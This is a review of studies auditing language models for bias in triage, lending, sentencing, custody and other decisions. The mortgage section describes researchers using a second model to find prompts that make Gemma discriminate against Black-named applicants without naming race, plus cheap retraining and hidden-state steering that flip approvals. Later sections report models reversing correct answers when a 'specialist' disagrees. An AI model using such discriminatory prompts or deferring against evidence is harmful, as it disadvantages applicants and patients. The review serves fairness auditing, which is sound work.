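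In two examples, the same kind of edit moved advice in opposite directions. One patient had stomach pain after a somewhat spicy lunch. When the patient sounded less sure of the symptoms and the cause, all five models began to recommend a test or other resource, which the physicians thought unnecessary in both versions. The other patient had cancer and had been having pain and difficulty swallowing for a week. The edit changed "difficulty" to "some difficulty" and added "likely" to the patient's question about whether this was a side effect. Four of the five models then stopped recommending either a visit or further tests, although the physicians wanted both. Accuracy scores count the two changes equally, even though the second is more dangerous.

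An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared four even older models with 36 medical students on 800 versions of cases. It also found the models more sensitive to gender and style, while the students were more sensitive to format. When AI turned a case into a dialogue or a summary, the students recommended fewer tests and more self-care. That may have been reasonable, since the new formats could have hidden clinical details or made them less prominent.

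### One extra line in a child's file

Unlike those two studies, an October 2026 audit of open models told the models which details to disregard. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used 352 real visits to a pediatric emergency department. The models rated each child on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (stable and unlikely to need any tests or treatment). The researchers then added a single line about the child's background or the state of the department, such as "Requires interpreter at triage", and asked for a new rating. The prompt told the models to ignore such details unless they directly changed the clinical urgency.

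The instruction often failed. Averaged over all the added lines, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B changed 40.8% of its ratings and MedGemma 27B changed 41.2%. MedGemma's changes were mostly toward less urgent ratings, and averaged about two levels on the five-level scale. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because both models gave identical answers when the researchers ran the same cases five times. (They excluded a tenth model that almost never did.)

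A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed 16.0% of its ratings. The researchers report its changes line by line, so it is the most useful model for seeing which direction the ratings moved.

| Line added to the file | Rated more urgent | Rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Needs an interpreter | 17.1% | 8.8% |
| White | 7.1% | 8.8% |
| Black | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| High-income neighborhood | 1.7% | 14.5% |
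| Low-income area | 8.5% | 3.1% |
| Stable housing | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 15.6% | 2.6% |
| Commercial insurance | 1.4% | 18.5% |
| No insurance | 5.1% | 14.5% |

Good news about a family's circumstances usually made the child seem less ill, and bad news usually did the opposite. Insurance fits this pattern only partly, because both lines about insurance lowered the urgency on balance. Mentioning the child's race changed many ratings but had little overall tendency to raise or lower them, and the results for White and Black children were similar.

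The table also shows why an audit should compare two added lines with each other, rather than one line with none. Stating that a child spoke English changed 19% of the ratings by itself. On balance, it moved about 9% of children to a less urgent level, while stating that a child needed an interpreter moved about 8% to a more urgent one. The difference between the two groups is therefore about 17 or 18 percentage points, which testing either line alone would not reveal.

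These shifts favor disadvantaged children, at least by shortening their wait. Omar and colleagues found something similar for homeless and Black patients. But triage sets an order, so moving one child up makes others wait longer, possibly including a housed child with the same symptoms.

Aljohani and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 pediatric cases rated by nurses. It changed only 5.3% of its ratings in response to incidental details. A model that ignored every added detail would also be stable, so they tested details that should matter. When the added line described the child as having a seizure, or as blue and needing help breathing, the new model raised the urgency in every case. The original model did so in 86% and 95% of cases, respectively.

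When the added line described a busy night or weekend shift, the trained model still changed 13.4% of its ratings, mostly to less urgent ones. A wrongly low rating is likely to delay a child's care most when the department is crowded.

The model also stayed stable on 245 cases in the style of the triage handbook, which the researchers present as an external check. The check may be weaker than it looks, because the model's training included 245 expert-written cases in the same style. A model trained on nurses' ratings could also learn the nurses' biases. The researchers cite studies that found triage ratings differed by patients' sex, race, language and insurance. Those studies compared different patients, so they are weaker evidence than paired tests, but they give a reason not to treat human triage as a neutral baseline.

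### When the same change is an error or good practice

In medicine, a detail can be irrelevant to one decision and important to the next, even for the same patient. One case in the 2024 version of the *Nature Medicine* study describes a weak-looking 40-year-old with vomiting and diarrhea. When the file listed the patient as homeless, at least five of the nine models added a mental health assessment. This was an error, because the reviewing physicians saw no reason for one.

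Suppose a model instead recommends keeping the homeless patient in for observation, when it would have sent a patient with a home away to rest. That could be good practice, because sending someone home with this illness assumes they have a bed, a toilet, clean water and a way to call for help if they get worse. Homelessness affects whether that plan is feasible, even if the illness is no more severe, but it would not by itself justify seeing the patient sooner.

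Omar and colleagues found that the models recommended admission more often for homeless patients, and suggest that the models associate homelessness too strongly with severe illness. They may be right, but some of the extra admissions could have been sensible planning. The models only chose a level of care, from outpatient to intensive, so their answers don't show why they recommended admission.

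Sex and age pose a different problem because they change how likely a disease is. A 30-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, but a man with the same pain can't. Gourabathina and colleagues excluded cases that contained words such as "pregnancy" or "ovarian" before swapping genders. This filter misses cases where pregnancy is possible but not mentioned. Their restriction to cases where the physicians' judgments didn't change is a useful second safeguard.

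Aljohani and colleagues separate two kinds of detail. They argue that race, language, insurance, income and housing shouldn't affect a triage rating unless they change the severity of the illness or the available history. Arrival by ambulance, a recent hospital stay or concerns about safety at home may carry real information. The untrained Qwen model raised the urgency in 33% of cases when the file mentioned safety concerns at home. That could be right for a toddler with an unexplained fracture but would be harder to defend for a child with an ordinary earache, and the 33% figure doesn't distinguish between such cases.

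Poorly made pairs can also make results hard to interpret. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put descriptions such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 medical exam questions. Six models changed 20.3% of their answers. But the software used an age of 45 whenever a question didn't begin with a description of the patient, even when the case was about a newborn. It also added a patient to at least one question about statistics. The models may therefore have changed some answers because the prompt was confusing, and no clinician checked the changed answers.

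### Newer models and real patients

The best evidence on recent models is the null result for triage in Vohra and Ravikiran's September 2026 audit of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. This is encouraging, but the audit didn't test housing, income or sexual orientation, which produced some of the largest effects in the older models. EQUITRIAGE adds evidence on Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers could check whether models have improved by running the 2025 study's cases and labels on current ones.

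All of these audits used written cases, and none measured what happened to patients. When the *Nature Medicine* study came out, Mount Sinai was still planning to pilot models in hospitals. Gourabathina and colleagues note that they didn't study how clinicians use or override a model's advice. A nurse who can see a child struggling to breathe may ignore a rating that is too low, but the same nurse may trust such a rating when the symptoms are less obvious.

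A hospital could measure the problem by turning incoming notes into counterfactual pairs and running a model on them. Nurses would not see the recommendations, so the test would not put patients at risk. Tools that patients use at home need a similar test of tone, because they depend on the patient's own description and there may be no clinician present to notice that "some difficulty" swallowing is serious.

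## What have audits of lending and legal work found?

In recent tests of mortgage decisions, an applicant's name has hardly affected whether a language model approves the loan. The legal results are more mixed. A sympathetic defendant did not sway models' rulings when there was a precedent to follow, but irrelevant facts changed their answers when they had to pick a number, such as a prison term or a parent's share of custody.

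### 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (May 2026), by Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann, is the most detailed mortgage audit. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications and gave them to Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model from 2025. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value), but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model could answer only "A" for approve or "B" for deny.

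The model approved 27.27% of the White-named applicants and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. The decision differed in 22 pairs, a flip rate of 1.5%. The model approved only the White-named applicant in 12 of those pairs and only the Black-named one in 10, a net gap of 0.13 percentage points. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.83, so chance alone would usually produce an imbalance at least this large.

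A yes-or-no answer can hide a small effect, so the researchers also compared how strongly the model preferred "A" to "B" and again found no racial difference. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B gave similarly even results. These results agree with Vohra and Ravikiran's lending test of newer models, but neither audit included a stronger cue, such as the sentence about religion in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan files.

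### A trace of race inside the model

Tripathy and Buckmann then looked inside Gemma, which processes a prompt in 48 layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The researchers took the hidden state at the point where the model gives its answer, subtracted the White-named version from the Black-named one, and averaged the result over all pairs. This average, which they call μ, shows how the model represents the two groups differently.

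The length of μ grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal and then suppresses it. But μ was about 1% of the size of the full hidden state both in the middle of the model and near the end, so much of its growth between those points may reflect growth in the hidden state as a whole.

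To find out whether the signal could affect decisions, they added it back in:

new hidden state = old hidden state + *d* × α × μ

Setting *d* to +1 pushes an application toward the Black average, and −1 pushes it toward the White average. The strength of the push is α, where 1 is about the difference that changing the name makes naturally. The researchers tested strengths up to 40. In a sample of 100 pairs, Gemma had approved 32 White-named applicants. Pushing these applications toward the Black average in layers 18 to 24, at full strength, turned almost all the approvals into denials. When the researchers took μ from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, a strength of 10 was enough to reverse all 32. But the layer-46 version of μ is much longer, so 10 times its length is still a very large push.

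Pushes in the other direction had much less effect, and no push turned many denials into approvals. This asymmetry is some evidence that the intervention did more than disrupt the model. In Qwen2.5, however, the pattern reversed, and the most effective push moved Black-named applications toward the White average. This reversal makes it hard to interpret the hidden signal as a belief that Black applicants are worse risks. In Llama 3.1, the pushes mostly made the output incoherent.

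As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting differences had much less effect on decisions, but they were also much smaller, so the weaker effect may be partly due to their size rather than their direction. A stricter control would have used a change of equal size in a random direction.

### Does a hidden signal matter if the decisions are even?

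Changing an applicant's name naturally changes the model's hidden state, but with this exact prompt the decisions stayed even. Tripathy and Buckmann worry about what happens when somebody changes the prompt or retrains the model.

The researchers used a second model to search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-named applicants without mentioning race. They ran the search four times and tested the winning instructions on 500 new pairs. With the most effective instruction, Gemma approved 37.6% of White-named applicants and 10.0% of Black-named ones. With the next most effective, the rates were 24.4% and 2.8%. Both instructions told Gemma to consider the applicant's name. Gemma discriminated when the request was indirect, although it refused a plain instruction to deny Black applicants.

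The other two instructions didn't mention names, and they produced gaps of 7.8 and 1.8 points. The instruction with the larger gap was to favor careers and places of residence typical of the lender's most stable past customers. Under it, the model approved Black-named applicants at half the rate of White-named ones. This is arguably the most worrying result in the paper, because a manager could write a similar instruction without thinking about race.

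The researchers also retrained Gemma to reject Black-named applicants by adding 5,888 trainable numbers to the model's 12 billion, for less than a dollar of computing. Someone could therefore remove the model's even-handedness very cheaply. The result isn't evidence that Gemma was already prejudiced, since a model that can tell the names apart could probably learn any rule about them.

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators should require tests of a model's internals as well as its decisions. Their prompt experiment also supports the simpler precaution of repeating the name test whenever a lender rewrites the model's instructions.

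### Other mortgage tests

Earlier mortgage prompts produced larger gaps. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), the prompts asked models to act as loan officers and stated the applicant's race outright. When the only other information was a credit score, the quoted interest rate often depended on race (in 51% of cases in one comparison). Adding details such as the loan amount and the loan-to-value ratio generally made the gaps smaller and rarer, which fits the idea that an incidental detail has less influence when the prompt includes more relevant information. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

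Lenders do more than approve or deny loans. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the questions that come up while a lender prepares a mortgage. The best commercial model scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed answers. The models also showed a systematic bias, linked to non-English names, in whom they perceived as foreign. Mistaking a citizen for a foreigner could lead a lender to ask for extra immigration papers, a burden that a test of approvals would miss. The team's method for adjusting the models' confidence reduced this bias and raised the best score to 83.6%.

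### What repayments reveal

All these tests change an input and watch the output. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, December 2025) instead examines how real loans turned out. The audit covers 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform issued in 2019. The platform's software used conventional machine learning, not a language model, and approved and priced loans without human involvement.

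The audit uses the economist Gary Becker's idea that if a lender prices risk accurately, loans to every group should earn about the same return after defaults. If one group's loans earn more, that group is paying too much for its level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. By this measure, Black borrowers and men got favorable terms for their risk, and women overpaid.

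Comparing default rates would have been simpler but misleading. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of about 2% and most in another have about 8%, the second group will default more often even though the lender applied the same rule to both.

The gaps in profit most likely arose because the platform misjudged risk. Coots and colleagues also considered the platform's policy of aiming for higher returns on riskier loans, but Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest, so this policy should have made their loans more profitable. Differences in how borrowers shop around didn't explain the gaps either. The researchers couldn't see the platform's risk scores, so they trained their own model on the same information, leaving out race and sex. This model underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly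 overestimated them among women. Adding race and sex corrected the errors, but it would also have cut approvals for Black applicants by 3 percentage points, and US law forbids lenders to use either characteristic.

A swap test would have found nothing wrong with this platform. Its model didn't use race or sex, so changing them couldn't change a decision. The errors arose because the remaining information predicted risk differently for different groups, and they were visible only in the repayments.

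Repayment data can miss discrimination too. A lender that turned away qualified Black applicants at random could pass this test, because people who get no loan have nothing to repay. The method also needs years of data, and the platform had to infer each borrower's race from surname and location. A swap test can cover refusals and run before a lender issues any loans. However, it measures only the effect of the detail the auditor changes, so a language model could treat Emily and Lakisha identically and still overcharge women.

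### Irrelevant facts in Chinese criminal cases

Lending audits can use repayment records, but nobody knows the correct sentence in a criminal case, so legal audits rely mostly on swaps. In an especially large audit, *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed facts that shouldn't affect the sentence, producing 177,100 versions. The 65 kinds of fact included the defendant's sex, ethnicity and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The team left out crimes where a fact could be legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Sixteen models, mostly small or mid-sized and without reasoning, then set prison terms.

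Changing one of these facts altered the outcome in about 15–18% of cases, even at temperature 0. The main text doesn't compare this rate with how often outcomes change by chance, so some of the changes may be random.

The evidence of a consistent direction is stronger. For each model, the researchers tested whether each of 96 variations made sentences longer or shorter on average. At their looser significance threshold, chance alone would produce about ten significant results per model. Fourteen of the 15 models tested at temperature 0 had more than chance could plausibly explain. This comparison may overstate the certainty because it assumes the 96 tests are independent, when they reuse the same cases. The number of significant results also doesn't show how many months a variation would add to or take off a defendant's sentence.

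The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age had one in only one model. In models where the defendant's sex mattered, women generally got shorter sentences. Defendants registered as rural residents tended to get longer ones. Earlier research found the same tendencies among human judges. The level of the court was one of the most influential facts. Higher courts usually hear more serious crimes, so a model may associate them with long sentences even when the crime is the same.

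The models were also bad at the task. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, or 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can't be off by more than 100%, so many must have been far too long. More accurate models showed more bias, perhaps because they had learned the courts' prejudices along with their rules. Newer models were no less biased than older ones, but the sample is from 2025 and included little reasoning.

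### Prestige and victimhood

Some irrelevant facts sway judgments by creating a general impression of a person. In the *halo effect*, one attractive quality, such as prestige, influences unrelated judgments. In the *virtuous victim effect*, people think better of someone's character because another person has wronged them. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, March 2026) tested DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT 5 for both effects, and compared the results with those from earlier experiments and court cases involving people.

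| What changed in the story | Effect on the models | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad | Student's moral character rated 0.5–1.9 points higher out of 9 | 0.5 points higher |
| The employer in a discrimination case is prestigious | Compensation 1.6–3.1 times as high | About 3 times as high |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer in prison | 8 months longer |
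| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence rated 0.1–0.6 points more likely out of 10 | 1.5 points more likely |

Claude gave no usable answers to the last two stories. The models seem to treat victims more generously than people do, and to be swayed less by credentials. But each row is based on one story, with about ten answers per version, so the effects might not appear in another case. The answers also varied a lot between runs, and Gemini's compensation awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

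The compensation result is the most convincing because all five models' awards clearly shifted in the same direction. However, a model may treat prestige as a sign of wealth and set a larger award so that it has a real financial effect on the company.

Liu also tested whether the models, like people, rate an assault victim lower if the victim had at first consented to intimacy. None did, but only the two ChatGPT versions rated victims both with and without earlier consent. Both gave every victim the maximum of 9, which left no room for a higher rating.

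### Who gets the children?

People also ask chatbots about their own legal problems. In January 2026, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues published *Gender Bias in LLMs*, which describes a test based on a Czech divorce. The parents, Adam and Eve, have two children, similar incomes and a mortgage. The researchers gave one parent a serious problem, such as heroin use or violence, and asked the models what share of the time the children should spend with each parent. In a neutral version, the parents were called Parent1 and Parent2. Each model answered every version 20 times.

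Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the oddest answers. The table shows the average share of time that it gave to the parent with the problem.

| The parent's problem | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injects heroin | 19% | 5% | 19% | 10% |
| Physically harms the children | 8% | 67% | 3% | 3% |
| Physically harms the other parent | 27% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Controls the children's social contacts | 35% | 60% | 37% | 38% |
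| Moves the children away without consent | 29% | 70% | 34% | 65% |

Taken at face value, these results mean the model would usually leave children with a mother who bruises them. A recording error might explain some of this. If the software had saved Adam's share in place of Eve's, her true share would be about 32% after violence against Adam and 40% after controlling the children, close to the neutral results. Her results for harming the children also varied enormously between runs, as they would if some entries were correct and others reversed. This is conjecture, and it is hard to check from the saved data because the software generally discarded the full text of successful answers.

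In the last row, Eve kept far more time than Adam after moving the children, but Parent2 also kept far more than Parent1. Eve and Parent2 had both stayed home when the children were small. The model may have given weight to that history, or guessed from it that Parent2 was the mother. A cleaner test would also have included a version in which Adam stayed home.

The neutral version helps separate the effect of the names from that of the roles. Across all nine problems, Eve got about 3 points more than Adam from Llama 3.3, 4 from GPT-5 nano, 8 from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18 from Claude Haiku 4.5. Subtracting the gap between Parent2 and Parent1 leaves about 0 points for Llama, 5 each for GPT-5 nano and Gemini, and 15 for Claude. Harašta and colleagues ran no significance tests and call their results preliminary. They also used only one pair of names, Adam and Eve, which have associations of their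 own.

Czech custody law is neutral between mothers and fathers, but courts gave sole custody to the mother in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. A model trained on older cases might therefore favor mothers more than a court would today. A father who trusted its answer could give up a claim he might have won.

### Judging people by their dialect

The way a person writes can reveal group membership without a name or a label. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models make covertly racist decisions about people based on dialect. The researchers adapted the *matched guise* technique, in which people listen to recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. They gave the models tweets with the same meaning in African American English or Standard American English and asked for descriptions of the author, without needing to mention race in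 the prompt.

Researchers have since run similar tests on newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models and more than 144,000 responses. When the models labeled matched texts for qualities such as anger and toxicity, dialect influenced the labels in line with stereotypes. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias grows when a model processes both versions together, much as small gender preferences grew in Rozado's hiring test when models chose between two CVs.

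*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (September 2026) applies the method to three housing scenarios, which comes closer to deciding a case than describing a writer does. It also adds two Nigerian varieties of English to the American ones. Two native speakers checked the Nigerian sentences, but a language model wrote them, so the test partly reflects the model's imitation of Nigerian English.

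### Are models harder to sway than judges?

Some legal experiments have found models less responsive to irrelevant facts than people are. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a test that 31 US federal judges had already taken. The test was an appeal in a war crimes case, with versions that varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent, four in all. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. When the researchers told the model to consider sympathy, it dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant, according to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

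This was one case and one model, but *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found similar rigidity in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored whether the result was just, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the law. Asking them to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

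Newer models may behave the same way. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment, where human judges and models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules correctly every time. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes a test by Posner and Saran that compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a traffic accident case and varied how sympathetic the parties were. It reports that GPT-5 was right every time.

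Human judgment isn't a demanding standard here, since even a roll of dice has shifted the sentences that legal experts propose. But consistent judgments can still be unfair. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found that models were more consistent than human jurors but still biased, particularly against White defendants. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), the models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. That helps if the aim is to reduce disparities between judges. However, any system that always gives a middling sentence will be close to the average, and if the judges share a prejudice, the average will reflect it.

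The conflict with the Chinese results may come from how much discretion the question leaves. An appeal with a clear precedent has a right answer that a model can find in the legal materials, but a prison term or a custody split can take many reasonable values, so a weak association with an irrelevant fact can change the model's answer. This explanation fits the studies here, but nobody has tested it directly, and the studies also differ in their models, languages and legal systems. An experiment could test it by giving the same model the same irrelevant fact in two cases, one with a fixed rule and one with wide discretion.

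Posner and Saran don't consider GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy a clear advantage. They argue, in a passage quoted in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome.

### From verdicts to drafts

Most of the legal evidence here concerns simulated verdicts, sentences and awards, but much legal work is writing. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, says some colleagues already use AI to summarize transcripts and create timelines. Lawyers and their clients can also ask a model for a demand letter, an asylum statement or advice about a settlement.

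A draft can be biased without containing a false statement. A model might leave lost wages out of one client's demand letter and include them in another's. It might write that one asylum seeker "described" an attack and that another "alleged" one. In settlement advice, it might suggest a lower opening figure to some clients. *What's in a Name?* (2024) found that changing names produced racial and gender disparities in models' advice on a range of subjects. Similar disparities are therefore plausible in settlement advice, though the models tested are now old.

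Dialect could cause a less obvious kind of omission. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured how predictable different continuations of a text were to six models. After a passage in African American English, a continuation in Standard American English was more predictable to all six than one in African American English. When the models had to choose between the two, the results varied. Microsoft's Phi-4 picked the standard version 59.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 picked the African American English version 63.4% of the time.

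A model that standardizes a client's words can change the evidence. In African American English, "he be following me" means he does it regularly. A draft statement that says "he was following me" loses the repetition, which may be the main point in a stalking case. The study didn't test legal statements, so this example only illustrates the risk.

A law firm could check its own tool by generating several drafts from each version of a client's file. A lawyer who doesn't know which version produced which draft would then record the facts included, the remedies requested, the sums proposed and the words that express doubt. Differences between drafts from the same version would show how much variation to expect by chance.

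## Which details other than group membership matter?

Most of the tests described so far changed who the person was, although a candidate's place in a list and a patient's tone also affected judgments. Researchers have closely studied three other influences: the prestige of a source (*authority*), positive or negative wording of the same fact (*framing*), and irrelevant numbers (*anchoring*). In some tests, these affect models' judgments more than names do, but the comparison is difficult because a source's prestige can be real evidence.

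### Prestige, wording and names compared

The broadest comparison is ICE-Guard, which Basu and Chakraborty ran in February 2026 and published in March. They wrote 3,000 vignettes covering ten fields and three types of change, with 100 for each combination. Demographic changes replaced names or stated characteristics. Authority changes replaced, for example, a Harvard study with a community college study. Framing changes reworded the same fact, for example from "95% of patients survived" to "5% of patients died". Eleven models chose from a short list of decisions.

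The table shows how often the decision flipped. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

| Field | Demographic | Authority | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Content moderation | 4.7% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Healthcare | 0.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Lending | 0.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Criminal justice | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Education | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
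| Average of all ten fields | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Average without finance | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that research has focused too narrowly on demographics. But when finance is excluded, all three averages fall below the roughly 5% flip rate they measured for trivial edits. Only three of the 30 combinations have a 95% confidence interval entirely above that rate: authority in finance, authority in hiring, and framing in finance.

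As discussed earlier, though, that noise floor is probably too high. If all three types of change were tested on similar cases, noise can't account for much more than the 2.2% found for demographic swaps, and the other two averages are clearly higher. The ranking is therefore plausible, but the size of the effect in most fields is uncertain.

The samples are also small. Each model judged only 10 of the 100 vignettes in each combination, so pooling all eleven models gives about 110 pairs. The 22.6% for authority in finance comes from about 24 flips. If every model saw the same ten finance cases, two cases that flipped in all eleven models would account for 22 of those flips.

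The low flip rates in criminal justice also need caution, because they don't rule out a problem. On the cases built from real criminal records, GPT-5.2 flipped 14% of its decisions after authority changes (7 of 50) and 16% after framing changes (8 of 50), though these counts are small.

### When is prestige evidence?

One finance vignette has two versions, which give the same revenue, growth and share price relative to earnings for a company. A top JP Morgan analyst recommends the stock in one, and a retail investor's blog recommends it in the other. The model answered "buy" to the first and "hold" to the second. ICE-Guard counts this as an error, but an investor who knew only a few figures about the company might reasonably give the analyst's opinion more weight. There is no similar justification for changing a decision because of a defendant's name, so some of the models' greater sensitivity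 to authority than to demographics may be good judgment.

Whether models should defer to analysts depends on how good analysts are. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) compared the ratings in 8,868 analyst reports with later stock returns. The analysts were right about 33% of the time, whereas answering "neutral" every time on the same three-way scale would have been right 40% of the time. The models followed them anyway. When the researchers deleted the sentence giving the rating, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of reports, so it could have matched a false rating, meaning one the analyst hadn't given, on at most 12.6% of them. When they inserted a false rating, GPT-5 matched it 33.5% of the time. That deference is hard to defend, although the test didn't compare famous banks with bloggers.

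*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) tested whether models reverse their answers more often when an assistant that disagrees with them is labeled a specialist. Models answered a yes-or-no question based on an excerpt in medicine, science or law, then decided again after another assistant disagreed. In the most controlled version, the other assistant always gave the same two-sentence argument, and only its description changed, from anonymous to a specialist in the field. The specialist label raised the reversal rate by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, it raised the rate by 2.0 points on average.

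A reversal helps if the first answer was wrong, but a model that is usually right has few wrong answers to correct. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. If it abandons 10% of its right answers, it loses nine, so it has to correct nine of its ten wrong ones to break even. In general, a model with accuracy *a* has to reverse wrong answers at *a*/(1 − *a*) times the rate at which it reverses right ones. When a specialist disagreed without giving an argument, only Claude Opus 4.8 met this threshold, and it hardly ever changed its answer.

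Disagreement itself caused much of the loss in accuracy. Compared with anonymous disagreement, disagreement attributed to a specialist lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5.2 points but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 2.4. The models also responded to stated reliability. Adding that the expert might be wrong cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate from 7.8% to 1.4%, which suggests that it treats a credential partly as evidence.

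The rank of the person endorsing an answer can by itself greatly change a model's accuracy. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to medical exam questions, naming an answer and the kind of person who favored it. A small DeepSeek-R1 model got 54% right without the added line. A wrong answer from a first-year medical student lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points, while a wrong answer from a board-certified physician lowered it by 36. A right answer from the physician raised it by 38. Physicians are right more often than first-year students, so some deference would help in practice. But a senior doctor's mistaken note could override a correct reading of the case when a second opinion would be most useful.

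Naming a source can also reveal the source's group membership. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) found that four models agreed less with the same statements when told a person from China had written them.

### The same fact in other words

Describing the same odds as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure can change a model's advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) described 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights in both ways, at several levels of probability. Seven models could recommend the action, advise against it, or answer "uncertain". The recommendation changed in 32.4% of pairs, with rates ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers reran the same wording on three models, only about 7% of answers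 changed, so noise explains little of the difference.

But only 0.63% of pairs switched between "yes" and "no". Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" with the positive wording to "no" with the negative wording. If a tool passes uncertain cases to a person, the wording could determine which cases get human review.

Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of noise. Telling the models to work out the underlying probabilities themselves reduced them only to 22.8%.

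*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models on versions of the classic framing problem, in which one program saves 200 of 600 people for certain and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Answering without reasoning first, the models chose the certain option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the prompt described losses instead of gains. Reading four short notes about the options shrank this gap from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but widened it from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. The notes mostly counted against the gamble, so they may have made the certain option look better under either wording without making the models less sensitive to wording.

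Reasoning may help more. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on risky choices and found that framing affected the conversational models but not the reasoning ones. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, changed about a third of their recommendations in the test by Zhang and colleagues, so the finding can't hold for every task. The results might differ because a model can calculate the expected payoff of a gamble, while whether to accept a treatment with a 60% chance of success also depends on what the patient wants. Neither study tested this explanation.

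### Dice and sentences

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues adapted the dice experiment that shifted legal experts' sentences. They ran it in October on JEV, the decision model from the hiring audits that returns probabilities instead of text. They added a line before a shoplifting case, giving the total of two dice. JEV then assigned probabilities to sentences from 3 to 9 months, and the researchers took the weighted average. For example, 60% on six months and 40% on seven would give 6.4 months.

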